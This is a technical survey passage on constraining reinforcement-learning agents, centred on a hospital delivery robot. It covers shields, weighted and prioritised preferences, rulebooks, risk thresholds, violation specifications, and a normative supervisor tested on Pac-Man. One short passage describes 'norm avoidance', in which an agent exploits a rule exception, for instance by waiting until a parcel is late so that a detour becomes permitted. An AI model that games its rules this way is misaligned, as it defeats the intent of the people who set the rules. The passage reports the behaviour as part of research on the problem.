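Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields for environments with known probabilities and for games against opponents. The user describes the environment in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems, states the property and chooses a threshold. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. It then attaches to Gymnasium, the standard Python interface between agents and environments, as a pre-shield or a post-shield. The user must also supply a function that maps the agent's observations to states of the model, and an error in this function undermines the shield just as a wrong label does. An accompanying package generates the PRISM model for a family of grid worlds.

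TempestPy lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small models. The delivery robot's model, with 528 states, is easily small enough. The robot's designers would include the previous corridor reading as a variable in the model, so that H1 becomes a condition on the current state.

MASA-Safe-RL covers a wider range of constraints, including limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of a breach, and safety rules written as automata. FMAI, a research group at Imperial College London, developed it, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built their experiments on it. MASA includes test environments, standard learning algorithms and two shielded ones. It does not translate temporal formulas. According to the documentation of its logic module, it accepts automata whose transition conditions contain no temporal operators, so the hospital would have to enter the three-state automaton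 for H1 itself. The developers say the library is at a very early stage and have withdrawn at least one release because of bugs.

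## Writing soft preferences and ranking their violations

A shield often leaves the robot with several permitted actions. To choose among them, the hospital has to rank the traces they lead to. A trace that satisfies both S1 and S2 clearly ranks above one that violates either, and a trace that violates both ranks last. It is harder to rank a late delivery through the corridor against an on-time delivery by the detour.

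### A choice between waiting and the detour

Suppose the robot is at the depot with a full battery, and a person is in the corridor when a request arrives at time 0. The shield permits the robot to wait or to take the detour. The detour delivers the parcel at step 5 and breaks only S2. If the robot waits, H1 permits it to enter the corridor by step 4 with probability q. In that case waiting breaks nothing, because the trip takes 2 moves. Otherwise the robot goes through the corridor later and breaks only S1. The comparison leaves out the trip home after the delivery.

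H1 requires two clear readings in a row, so q depends on the readings at steps 1 to 4. If each reading is independently clear with probability 0.9, q is 0.972. If that probability is 0.7, q is 0.784, and if it is 0.5, q is 0.5.

### Weighted sums

The simplest scheme gives each rule a weight and adds up the violations:

cost(trace) = w₁ · v₁(trace) + w₂ · v₂(trace) + …

Here vᵢ is 1 if the trace breaks rule i and 0 if it does not. Suppose S1 has weight 3 and S2 has weight 1. The detour has a penalty of 1, and waiting has an average penalty of 3(1 − q), so waiting is better when q exceeds 2/3. If S1 has weight w instead of 3, this threshold becomes 1 − 1/w.

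The ratio of the weights sets how many violations of one preference are as bad as one violation of another. At 3 to 1, one late parcel is exactly as bad as three detours. Staff can dispute that ratio, which is an advantage over a preference hidden in a reward function. Finding weights that make a learning agent behave as intended is a separate problem.

The robot can also postpone its decision, since a detour that starts at step 1 still delivers by step 6. Suppose each reading is clear with probability 0.7. At time 0, q is 0.784, so the robot waits. If the corridor is still occupied at step 1, q falls to 0.637, which is below 2/3, and the robot should take the detour. If the corridor is clear, q rises to 0.847 and the robot should keep waiting. This plan has an expected cost of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for always waiting and 1 for taking the detour immediately.

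PDDL3, a version of the standard language for planning problems, supports weighted sums directly. Gerevini and colleagues developed it for the 2006 International Planning Competition. The designer gives each preference a name and a temporal constraint, using operators such as "always", "sometime" and "within". S1 becomes

(preference p1 (always-within 6 (request) (delivered))),

and S2 becomes a preference p2 that the robot is always off the detour. The designer then asks the planner to minimise 3 · (is-violated p1) + (is-violated p2).

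Amorese and Lahijanian (2023), in *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks*, object that planners of this kind treat temporal behaviour as either right or wrong and cannot reason about a robot's efficiency. This is true of the violation terms, although a PDDL3 metric may also include numerical quantities such as total time. In their scheme, the user writes a function of the costs the robot has accumulated when it completes each task. Suppose a robot should finish three tasks in order, but finishes them at costs of 20, 5 and 10. In the right order, the costs would have been 5, 10 and 20. The first task is therefore 15 units late and the others are early, so the function returns 15.

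Amorese and Lahijanian keep this number separate from the plan's total cost and compute the Pareto front, the set of plans for which any improvement on one measure would worsen the other. For the hospital, the measures could be lateness and charge used. If the corridor opens too late, the front contains both a punctual detour that uses 5 units and a late trip through the corridor that uses 2. Someone can then see the options before deciding how to weigh lateness against charge, but a robot working alone at night needs a rule for choosing among them.

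A weighted sum also hides which rules the robot broke. A total of 3 could mean one late parcel or, if the hospital counts every breach, three detours. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, similarly object that an earlier method, which optimises a weighted sum, leaves nobody able to tell how far the controller meets each preference without inspecting the controller. Logging each rule's violations separately solves the problem for finished runs, but it does not show a designer in advance what the controller will sacrifice.

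### Strict priority and a planner that uses it

A strict priority order compares two traces on the highest rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties, so no improvement on a lower rule can make up for a worse result on a higher one. If S1 ranks above S2, a punctual detour is preferred to a late delivery through the corridor. Swapping the two rules reverses that preference.

Rahmani and O'Kane (2020), in *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, built a planner that must satisfy a hard LTL formula φ and then satisfies the best selection from a ranked list of soft formulas ψ₁, …, ψₙ. In their example, a robot that entertains the residents of a retirement home must keep visiting both common rooms forever. The soft formulas include requests such as "if you make balloon animals in room 1, do the same in room 2", while the residents of room 2 might prefer no balloon animals at all.

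With n soft formulas ranked by priority, violating ψᵢ carries a penalty of n^(n−i). For three formulas, the penalties are 9, 3 and 1. Violating the top formula is therefore worse than violating both of the others, which adds up to 4, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is also the best one under strict priority.

1. It translates φ and every ψᵢ into Büchi automata.
2. It adds a trap state to each soft automaton where necessary, so that the automaton can go on reading a trace that has broken its formula. A broken soft rule then adds to the cost but does not rule out the plan.
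3. It combines all the automata with a map of the robot's possible moves to form a product, as for monitors.
4. It searches for a *lasso*, which is a path followed by a loop that the robot repeats forever. The loop must pass through an accepting state of the hard automaton. The plan pays for every soft automaton that has no accepting state on the loop.
5. To find a cheap lasso, it divides the product into groups of states that can all reach one another. It picks a group with the lowest cost, and then builds a path to the group and a loop inside it.

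Rahmani and O'Kane prove that finding the shortest optimal lasso is computationally hard, even to within a constant factor, so their planner builds a short one greedily.

Two features limit the planner's use in the hospital. It chooses every move itself, so its model leaves out visitors who might block the corridor. It also judges each formula only once, over the whole infinite run. A single detour permanently violates G ¬detour, so later detours add no further violation. A robot that had to take the detour on Monday would have no reason to avoid it for the rest of the week. The hospital can prevent this by counting detours or by judging each delivery separately.

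### Ordered choices between temporal goals

Preferences often have more than two levels. The ward may want a parcel within 6 steps, failing that within 10, and failing that at some point. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith designed a preference language in which the user lists temporal formulas from most to least desired and gives each a level, such as "best", "good" or "poor". A plan receives the level of the first formula it satisfies. If the user combines several preferences, the plan receives the worst of its levels when they are joined with "and", and the best when they are joined with "or". The user can also make a preference conditional, for example on the parcel being urgent.

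The levels have to mean the same thing for every rule, because the labels determine the trade-offs between rules even though they contain no numbers. If the hospital calls a delivery within 10 steps "good" and a detour "poor", a slightly late parcel ranks above a detour. Swapping the labels reverses the ranking.

In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023) apply ordered choice to environments with known probabilities. Their language adds two operators to LTLf. "A, or else B" prefers A and accepts B if A fails. "A & B" compares traces first on A, then on B. The number of ways to satisfy a formula, called opt, is 1 for a plain LTLf formula. The opt of "A, or else B" is the sum of the opts of A and B, and the opt of "A & B" is their product.

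Each trace has a rank k. If a trace satisfies the i-th option of A and the j-th option of B, its rank under A & B is

k = opt(B) · (i − 1) + j.

A trace's dissatisfaction score is k/(opt + 1), where opt is the value for the complete formula. A trace that satisfies none of the options scores 1. The planner turns the formula into a weighted automaton, combines it with the MDP, and finds the policy with the lowest expected score.

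For the robot, the formula is (S1, or else anything) & (S2, or else anything). Without "or else anything", a trace that broke either rule would score 1, however well it did on the other. The formula has four ranks:

| Trace | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both rules | 1 | 0.2 |
| Breaks only S2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Breaks only S1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Breaks both rules | 4 | 0.8 |

The detour scores 0.4. Waiting scores 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) on average, which is less than 0.4 when q exceeds 1/2. The formula ranks S1 above S2, but averaging makes S1 only twice as important as S2.

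Nothing the staff said justifies spacing the scores evenly. Suppose they add a middle option to S2, so that it reads "no detour, or else at most one, or else anything." A single detour still has rank 2, but a late delivery through the corridor now has rank 4, so waiting is better only when q exceeds 2/3. Adding the option changes the decision for any q between 1/2 and 2/3, even though it only distinguishes one detour from several and neither plan involves several. A hospital that uses this method should check what exchange rates its list of options produces.

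### Rulebooks and partial orders

Staff may have no view on which of two rules matters more, and a *rulebook* can leave such pairs unranked. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook has three parts.

- A *realization* is a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone else. The set of all realizations is Ξ.
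- A *rule* is a function r : Ξ → [0, ∞) that measures how badly a realization violates it, with 0 for full compliance.
- A *rulebook* is a pair (R, ≤), where R is a finite set of rules and ≤ is a preorder on R. A preorder is a relation in which every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and in which r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₂ ≤ r₃ together imply r₁ ≤ r₃.

A preorder can put one rule above another, give them equal rank, or leave them incomparable. This ranking of rules leads to a ranking of outcomes. Realization x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r on which x does worse (r(x) > r(y)), there is a rule r′ of strictly higher priority on which x does better (r′(x) < r′(y)). Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is itself a preorder, so it can't produce a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

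If S1 is above S2, the detour ranks higher than a late delivery because it does better on S1, the more important rule, though worse on S2. If the two rules are incomparable, a trace that keeps both is still best and one that breaks both is worst, but the rulebook does not rank the two traces in between. The robot's supplier may then choose either, for instance the one that uses less charge. When every pair of different rules has a strict order, the rulebook reduces to strict priority.

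Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle. Trajectory a stops behind it, b squeezes past within the lane, and c and d leave the lane to keep a safe distance, with d taking the longer path. Getting past the obstacle is the highest rule and path length is the lowest. Lane-keeping and clearance sit between them and are incomparable with each other. The rulebook ranks b above a, c above d, and d above a, but does not rank b against c or d. Putting lane-keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a, and the reverse gives c, d, b, a.

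Designers can refine a rulebook in three ways without overturning any strict preference it already contains. They can rank two rules that were incomparable, merge rules of equal rank into one (for instance by a weighted sum), or add a new rule below all the others. A national regulator could therefore publish a base rulebook and leave the details to regions and manufacturers. Adding a rule at the top or in the middle could overturn existing strict preferences.

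The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, groups rules and reorders the groups to suit the context. For an ambulance on duty, making progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. The hospital could put S1 above S2 for blood samples and reverse that order for laundry at night.

Even the top rule in a rulebook is not a hard constraint in the sense of H1 and H2. Censi and colleagues do not use a concept of infeasibility, because a car whose options are all bad must still pick the least bad one. The robot's shield removes actions before any are ranked, so the hospital's rulebook needs only S1 and S2.

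### Strict priority when the outcome is uncertain

With S1 strictly above S2, the obvious way to compare two plans is to prefer the one with the lower probability of breaking S1. The detour never breaks S1, and waiting breaks it with probability 1 − q, so the detour is preferred for every q below 1. At q = 0.999, the robot would pass the sleeping patients a thousand times to prevent one late parcel on average. Waiting becomes better only at q = 1, where the plans tie on S1.

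S2 can affect the decision only when the plans have exactly the same risk on S1, which rarely happens when the probabilities come from a model or from data. This is a general weakness of ranking rules this way, because in practice the lower rules rarely affect the decision.

Converting the order into costs doesn't preserve it either. With two soft rules, Rahmani and O'Kane's formula gives costs of 2 and 1. These reproduce strict priority when outcomes are certain, but a planner that averages them over uncertain outcomes will choose to wait whenever q exceeds 1/2. It would choose the detour for every q below 1 only if the weight on S1 were unlimited.

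The best defence of strict priority starts from the fact that, with any finite weight, enough minor breaches outweigh a serious one. If the top rule concerned injuries and the lower one noise, staff could reasonably hold that no number of noise breaches outweighs an injury, and a weighted sum would misrepresent their view. A strict order is also easier to specify, because staff only have to say which rule matters more. They can check any decision by finding the highest rule on which the options differ. On this view, the absurd result at q = 0.999 comes from treating a tiny risk of lateness as if it were a late delivery. The hospital can keep the order and decide separately how much risk matters.

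Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, does this by giving each rule r a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The rule's new violation score for a plan is

max(ρ − γ, 0).

All plans whose risk is at or below a rule's threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the next rule can decide between them. Suppose the risk measure for S1 is the probability of a late delivery, with a threshold of γ = 0.1, and the threshold for S2 is 0. Waiting is preferred if its probability of a late delivery, 1 − q, is at most 0.1, so q must be at least 0.9.

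| Scheme | Waiting beats the detour when |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 3 for S1 and 1 for S2 | q > 2/3 |
| Rahmani and O'Kane's costs, averaged | q > 1/2 |
| Ordered choice, average score | q > 1/2 |
| Strict priority, S1 above S2 | q = 1 |
| Strict priority, S2 above S1 | Always |
| S1 and S2 incomparable | q = 1 (neither plan wins otherwise) |
| S1 above S2, with a threshold of 0.1 on S1 | q ≥ 0.9 |

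The threshold removes the absurd result but introduces its own abrupt change: the robot waits at q = 0.9 and takes the detour at q = 0.89, although the plans have hardly changed. It also accepts a 10% risk of lateness whether this avoids ten detours or one. As with a shield's risk threshold, small risks add up, and 100 requests could lead to 10 late parcels. Strict priority with thresholds therefore suits pairs of rules that staff would refuse to trade at any exchange rate. Weights are better suited to late parcels and noisy detours, since most wards would accept a few of one to avoid many of the other.

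The choice of risk measure matters as much as the threshold. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows down, some may think it is giving way and step into the road. The highest-ranked rule is to avoid collisions, followed by keeping to the lane. The two lowest rules, keeping traffic flowing and keeping passengers comfortable, are incomparable. Collision severity is the square of the impact speed.

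| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Severity if so | Expected severity | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane-keeping |

Keeping speed is less risky than slowing gently when risk is measured by expected severity, but riskier when it is measured by the worst case (225 against 175). Each of the four options is best under some setting. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance of collision, the car should keep its speed. If they accept no risk, it should brake hard, or move sideways if they also tolerate leaving the lane by a metre. The worst case ignores probability, so if they use it with a threshold of 200, the car should slow gently, even though this makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping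 speed does.

A compromise is the *conditional value at risk*, roughly the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses it for a simulated car merging onto a motorway. The rules, in order of priority, concern collisions, forcing the car behind to brake, the gaps to other cars, and comfort. An initial path that ignored the other cars exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 and the comfort threshold by 0.6. Within 50 milliseconds, the algorithm found a path that met every threshold except comfort, which it exceeded by 0.40. That time excludes evaluating the risks, which took about 370 calls to a traffic simulation with 200 scenarios.

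### Counting breaches, measuring them, or taking the worst

A ranking also depends on the measure of violation chosen for each rule. Censi and colleagues discuss a speed limit of 45 km/h. Under a yes-or-no measure, a car that has already broken the limit has no reason to slow down. They suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. Suppose one car drives at 46 km/h for 60 seconds and another at 90 km/h for 5 seconds. The second car does better by time alone, with 5 against 60, but the first does better when time is multiplied by excess, with 60 against 225.

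The same thing happens with S1. Suppose the robot has four deliveries to make and can follow one of three plans.

| Plan | Steps late on each delivery | Late deliveries | Total lateness | Worst lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

B has the fewest late deliveries, C the lowest total and A the mildest worst case. A yes-or-no measure over the shift ranks them equally, because every plan breaks S1 at least once. The choice of measure also affects whether waiting is better than the detour. If each step of lateness and each detour carries a penalty of 1, and late deliveries are 6 steps late on average, waiting is better only when 6(1 − q) < 1, or q > 5/6.

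The question comes up again when a designer combines several rules. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, construct controllers that satisfy a hard formula and come as close as possible to satisfying soft formulas of the form G φ. They distinguish four levels for each soft formula:

- φ always holds (G φ);
- φ holds from some point on (F G φ);
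- φ holds again and again, but also fails again and again (G F φ);
- on some trace, φ stops holding for good.

A controller's level is the level it guarantees on every trace, whatever the environment does. In one example, a museum robot has to enter the staff office to fetch a key, which violates a soft rule against going in. Entering once reaches the second level, which is better than entering repeatedly.

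Another example has two soft rules: the agent should not enter a narrow passage while it is occupied, and it should not enter the library, which is the alternative route. Controller A occasionally breaks both rules but keeps returning to compliance. Controller B always follows the passage rule but permanently abandons the library rule.

| Number of rules that hold | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
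| Again and again, or better | 2 | 1 |
| From some point on, or better | 0 | 1 |
| Always | 0 | 1 |

A wins 2 to 1 if the comparison starts with the weakest level, but B wins 1 to 0 if it starts with "always". The first order favors spreading the violations so that no rule fails completely, while the second favors keeping one rule intact even if the other fails. Dimitrova and colleagues use the first by default and say that the right choice usually depends on the application.

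Their program finds the best controller up to a given size by solving a weighted satisfiability problem. With two rules, the weights for the three levels, from weakest to strongest, are 4, 2 and 1, so A scores 8 and B scores 7. The computation can be slow. In their largest power-network problem, raising the size limit from 2 states to 8 increased the encoding and solving time from 0.28 to 3,111 seconds without improving the result.

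These levels fit the hospital's rules poorly. On a finite shift, both middle levels depend only on the last step. Even on an endless run, a robot that took the detour on every trip would reach the third level for S2, because *detour* is true only at the step when the detour starts. A count of detours per shift is a much better measure of what the patients experience.

STL's robustness value gives a finer scale, but it also depends only on the worst part of a combined formula. Let the margin for S1 be 6 minus the delivery step, and let the margin for S2 be minus the number of steps spent at the detour's four points. The punctual detour has margins of 1 and −4, so its value for "S1 and S2" is −4. A delivery through the corridor at step 8 has margins of −2 and 0, so it ranks higher, with a value of −2. Mehdipour and colleagues developed weighted STL, which lets the designer mark some parts of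 a formula, or some moments in a time window, as more important. In a simple version that multiplies the margin of S1 by 3, the late delivery's value falls to −6, below the detour's −4.

Weights do not fix the other problem with taking the minimum. Without weights, a robot on the detour scores −4 whether it arrives one step early or three steps late, so it has no incentive to hurry. Adding up the violations would give it one. Designers can use the worst violation for some rules and the sum for others, as Wongpiromsarn did for the merging car. The collision rule uses the worse of the violations towards the cars in front and behind, since a good gap in front does not make up for a crash behind. The comfort rule adds up harsh acceleration and sharp turning, since passengers feel both.

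## Acting when rules conflict or no action is permitted

At every step, the robot must choose one action based on the shield's list of permitted actions and the hospital's ranking of preferences. A program can make this choice in four stages.

1. Remove every action that could lead to a breach of a hard constraint. This leaves the set Allowed(x) for the current product state x.
2. Rank the remaining actions by the soft preferences and keep the best.
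3. If several actions tie, pick the one that the agent values most. Many learning algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s.
4. Record the agent's first choice, the action the robot carried out, and the rule that eliminated each alternative.

Suppose the robot is at the depot with 8 units, a request has been open for 4 steps, and H1 permits entry to the corridor. The agent's values are 6 for the detour, 5 for waiting and 4 for entering. The first stage removes the detour, which needs 10 units. Waiting would make the parcel late, so the second stage keeps only "enter". The log records that H2 eliminated the detour and S1 eliminated waiting. If it recorded only the replaced action, staff could not tell whether the low battery or the deadline was responsible. With no request open, the two permitted actions would tie in the second stage,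 and the robot would wait because waiting has the higher value.

Exact ties are rare when the ranking uses estimated risks, so the designers can treat actions as tied if their risk of a late delivery is within, say, 0.01 of the lowest. As with other per-step thresholds, the extra risk adds up over several steps.

### Ranking more than one step ahead

The second stage goes wrong if it counts only the breaches that the next step would cause. Suppose S1 ranks above S2, the battery is full, the corridor is busy and a request has just arrived. Starting the detour would break S2 at once, while waiting breaks nothing yet, so the robot waits. It waits again at the next step for the same reason, although this is its last chance to start the detour and deliver on time. At step 5, every action leads to a breach of S1, so S1 gives no reason to prefer any of them. S1 has therefore never affected the decision,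 despite ranking higher. If the corridor stays busy, the robot keeps waiting and the parcel never leaves the depot.

The ranking should therefore be based on the breaches each action is expected to lead to over the rest of the delivery. Neufeld and colleagues learn a separate value for each rule, estimating the discounted number of future breaches from a given product state. These values must all be estimated for the same later behaviour. At time 0, waiting carries no risk of breaching S1 if the robot will take the detour at the next step, and no risk of breaching S2 if it will never take the detour, but the robot cannot do both.

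### The robot stranded at the ward

Suppose the robot left the depot through the corridor with 7 units, as the shield allows, but its worn battery lost 4 units on the way instead of 2. It is now at the ward with 3 units, and someone is in the corridor. The robot can't take the detour, which needs 5 units. The corridor needs 2, so the robot can wait at most one step and still get home.

A breach is now certain, even if the corridor clears immediately. After one step, H1 would still forbid entry because the previous reading was not clear. After two steps, H1 would permit entry, but the robot would have only 1 unit left. The permitted set is empty, and the robot has four main options.

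| Option | What happens | Hard rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Start the detour | The battery is flat after 3 of the 5 moves | H2 |
| Enter now | The robot gets home with 1 unit, after meeting someone in the corridor | H1 |
| Wait one step, then enter if clear | The robot gets home with 0 units, after a single clear reading | H1 |
| Stay at the ward | The battery is flat after 3 steps | H2 |

The simplest response is a fixed fallback action, such as "stop and stay where you are". It is easy to test and to explain to staff. In this case, the robot would stay at the ward until its battery was flat. A robot that stopped in the corridor would block it, so the designers may need a different fallback action for each place.

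Another response is to choose the smallest breach, which requires a way to measure breaches. Counting broken rules doesn't help, because each option breaks one hard rule. The robustness value is misleading here. A flat battery gives H2 a value of −1 wherever the robot stops, but H1 consists of true-or-false propositions, so breaking it gives −∞ under the usual convention. Every breach of H2 therefore looks smaller than any breach of H1, regardless of how much harm each does. Counting only the next step's breaches is also risky. The robot would wait until it had 1 unit left. If the corridor had been clear for two readings by then, entering and waiting would each break only H2, and the agent might choose to enter based on its own values, leaving the robot stopped halfway through.

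The hospital can instead rank the hard constraints and use the ranking only when no action is permitted. H1 and H2 remain hard because no reward or soft preference can outweigh them. If H1 ranks above H2, the robot must either stay at the ward or take the detour, and S2 favours staying. If H2 ranks above H1, the robot goes home through the corridor, and the hospital would need a graded measure for H1 so that entering after one clear reading counts as better than entering while someone is there.

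*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) expresses rankings of rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming where a solver searches for consistent sets of conclusions. Each rule has a level, which works as a strict priority, and a weight, which the solver adds up within a level. In one example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to help the child has a higher level, so it overrides the promise, regardless of weight.

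Handing over to a person adds an option that the robot's model lacks. If a nurse reaches the robot and switches it off before the third step, some charge remains and the robot breaks neither hard rule. But the nurse may be busy, so the robot still needs an action to take while it waits. It should also call as soon as it leaves the safe set, which can happen well before it breaks a rule. For this robot, the best response is to call a nurse and stay at the ward, since a flat battery there is unlikely to hurt anyone.

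#### Slack in barrier functions

For continuous control, the counterpart of an empty permitted set is a barrier condition that no available motion can satisfy. The usual remedy is to relax the condition, as Yüksel and colleagues do for moving targets. Kushwaha and Biron call the amount of relaxation a slack variable, δ ≥ 0. With slack, the program minimises

‖u − u_agent‖² + Kδ², subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state) − δ,

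where K sets the price of relaxing the condition.

The robot that must stay 0.5 metres from people, with η = 0.2, may not be able to back away fast enough when a person walks towards it. If the person starts 1 metre away and the gap shrinks by 0.2 metres per step, the margin h falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on the first step. The condition requires at least 0.4, so δ must be 0.1. The robot is still 0.8 metres from the person and has not broken the distance rule. If the gap keeps shrinking at this rate, h reaches −0.1 on the third step and the robot breaks the rule.

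Slack can also weaken a condition that the robot could have met. Suppose the condition allows the robot to move 0.1 metres closer and the agent chooses to move 0.4. With K = 9, the optimal solution is to move 0.13 metres, which uses 0.03 of slack. Raising K to 99 reduces the excess to 0.003 but does not remove it. A safer procedure first finds the smallest possible δ, which is 0 here, and only then looks for the motion closest to the agent's choice. Slack suits distances and speeds better than a rule like H1, because the robot either enters a corridor or does not.

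### Duties after a breach, exceptions and permissions

Once a breach has happened or become unavoidable, some actions are still better than others. A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a rule for what to do once another rule has been broken. For example, the hospital could require the robot to travel in quiet mode if it breaches S2 by taking the detour. An *exception* instead suspends a rule in certain circumstances, so no breach occurs.

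Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a well-known puzzle about a holiday cottage. The cottage must not have a fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. A white fence inland is better than a green one but still breaks the first rule, while a green fence by the sea breaks no rule. Standard deontic logic, the oldest formal system for reasoning about duties, can't represent this. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so in that system a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the first rule.

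Treating a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception would be a serious mistake in the hospital, because the rule "The robot may take the detour if it is in quiet mode" would allow a quiet detour on every trip.

Exceptions to rules are often permissions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A self-driving car also needs definitions to apply these rules, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe". Without the first definition, the program could not infer that the prohibition covers right turns.

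Agents may learn to exploit exceptions. Alcaraz (2026) calls this *norm avoidance* in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. For example, if the hospital waives S2 for parcels that are already late, an agent that gains enough from the detour could wait for the deadline to pass.

### Why one LTL formula is not enough

The rule about quiet mode divides trips into three grades: no detour, a quiet detour and a noisy detour. An LTL formula can only be true or false of a trace, so it divides traces into two groups. The formula

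G ¬detour ∧ G (detour → quiet)

is false for both kinds of detour, so once the robot has set off on the detour, the formula gives it no reason to be quiet. Dropping the first part makes the formula true for a quiet detour, which then counts as perfect behaviour.

An obligation describes what ought to happen and remains in force even when the agent violates it, whereas an LTL formula describes only what happens on a trace. In their work on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues conclude that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation. They instead use *violation specifications*, formulas that become true exactly when the agent has broken a rule. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) introduced this approach earlier, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, so that an agent could learn from penalties for violations instead of rewards for compliance.

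The two rules about the detour become F detour and F (detour ∧ ¬quiet). A trip without a detour makes neither formula true, a quiet detour makes only the first true, and a noisy detour makes both true, which gives the three grades.

Neufeld and colleagues give a pattern for each of three kinds of obligation. In the table, β is the condition that triggers the obligation, α is what it requires, and d is the deadline.

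| Obligation | Violation specification | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: when β holds, α must hold | F (β ∧ ¬α) | H1: F (enter ∧ ¬(clear ∧ Y clear)) |
| Maintained: after β, α must hold until d | F (β ∧ (¬d U ¬α)) | After an alarm, stay out of the corridor until the reset: F (alarm ∧ (¬reset U enter)) |
| Deadline: after β, α must happen before d | F (β ∧ (¬α U d)) | S1: F (request ∧ (¬delivered U overdue)) |

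A maintained obligation still applies at the deadline step, so entering the corridor at the moment of the reset counts as a breach. A deadline obligation, however, must be met before that step. S1 accepts a delivery six steps after the request, so *overdue* must become true at the seventh step. A hospital that also wants to count a parcel still undelivered at the end of the shift as a breach can make *overdue* true then too.

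The designers can add an exception for urgent parcels either by narrowing the violation specification to F (detour ∧ ¬urgent) or by keeping F detour and adding an exception specification, F (detour ∧ urgent), which cancels the breach. The second way makes it easier to grant or withdraw the permission later.

Neufeld and colleagues tested these patterns in a simulated game in which a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but every route crossed one. With only the rule against dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both rules, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, even though the second lay on the way to more resources. Another test added a contrary-to-duty obligation that the merchant give up its goods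 if attacked in a dangerous area. The merchant obeyed in the area it could not avoid and still stayed out of the other.

### The normative supervisor

In the merchant game, the agent learned the rules during training. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues) instead adds the rules to an already trained agent. At each step, their supervisor receives the agent's state and possible actions, removes the actions that break a rule, and passes the rest to the agent, which picks the one with the highest Q-value.

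The supervisor works out which actions are forbidden with *defeasible deontic logic*, in which a rule normally leads to its conclusion but a stronger rule can defeat it. To prove that an action is forbidden, a theorem prover first finds a rule that applies and forbids it. It then checks that every opposing rule either doesn't apply or is defeated by a stronger rule supporting the prohibition. A permission works as a *defeater*, a rule that blocks a prohibition without making the action obligatory.

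The test was a "vegan" version of Pac-Man. In the usual game, Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The vegan rule forbids this. Suppose Pac-Man is in cell (2, 3) and a scared ghost is in cell (2, 4), just to the north. The prover concludes that the ghost is within reach, so moving north counts as eating it and is forbidden.

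If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor looks for the "lesser evil". For each action, it assumes that the action is obligatory and lets the prover find which rules then apply and which are defeated. The score is

number of rules complied with − number of rules violated.

The agent chooses among the highest-scoring actions, and the supervisor saves a report with the time and game state. The score gives every rule the same weight, so a hospital that used it would treat a breach of H1 as no worse than a breach of S2. The score also depends on how the rules are written, because splitting one rule into two makes it count twice.

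The main tests used an agent trained to eat scared ghosts, with 100 games for each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid dangerous places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

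The agent scored 292 fewer points per game under the vegan rule. The uneaten ghosts were worth 340 points, which more than accounts for the drop, so the agent otherwise played about as well as before.

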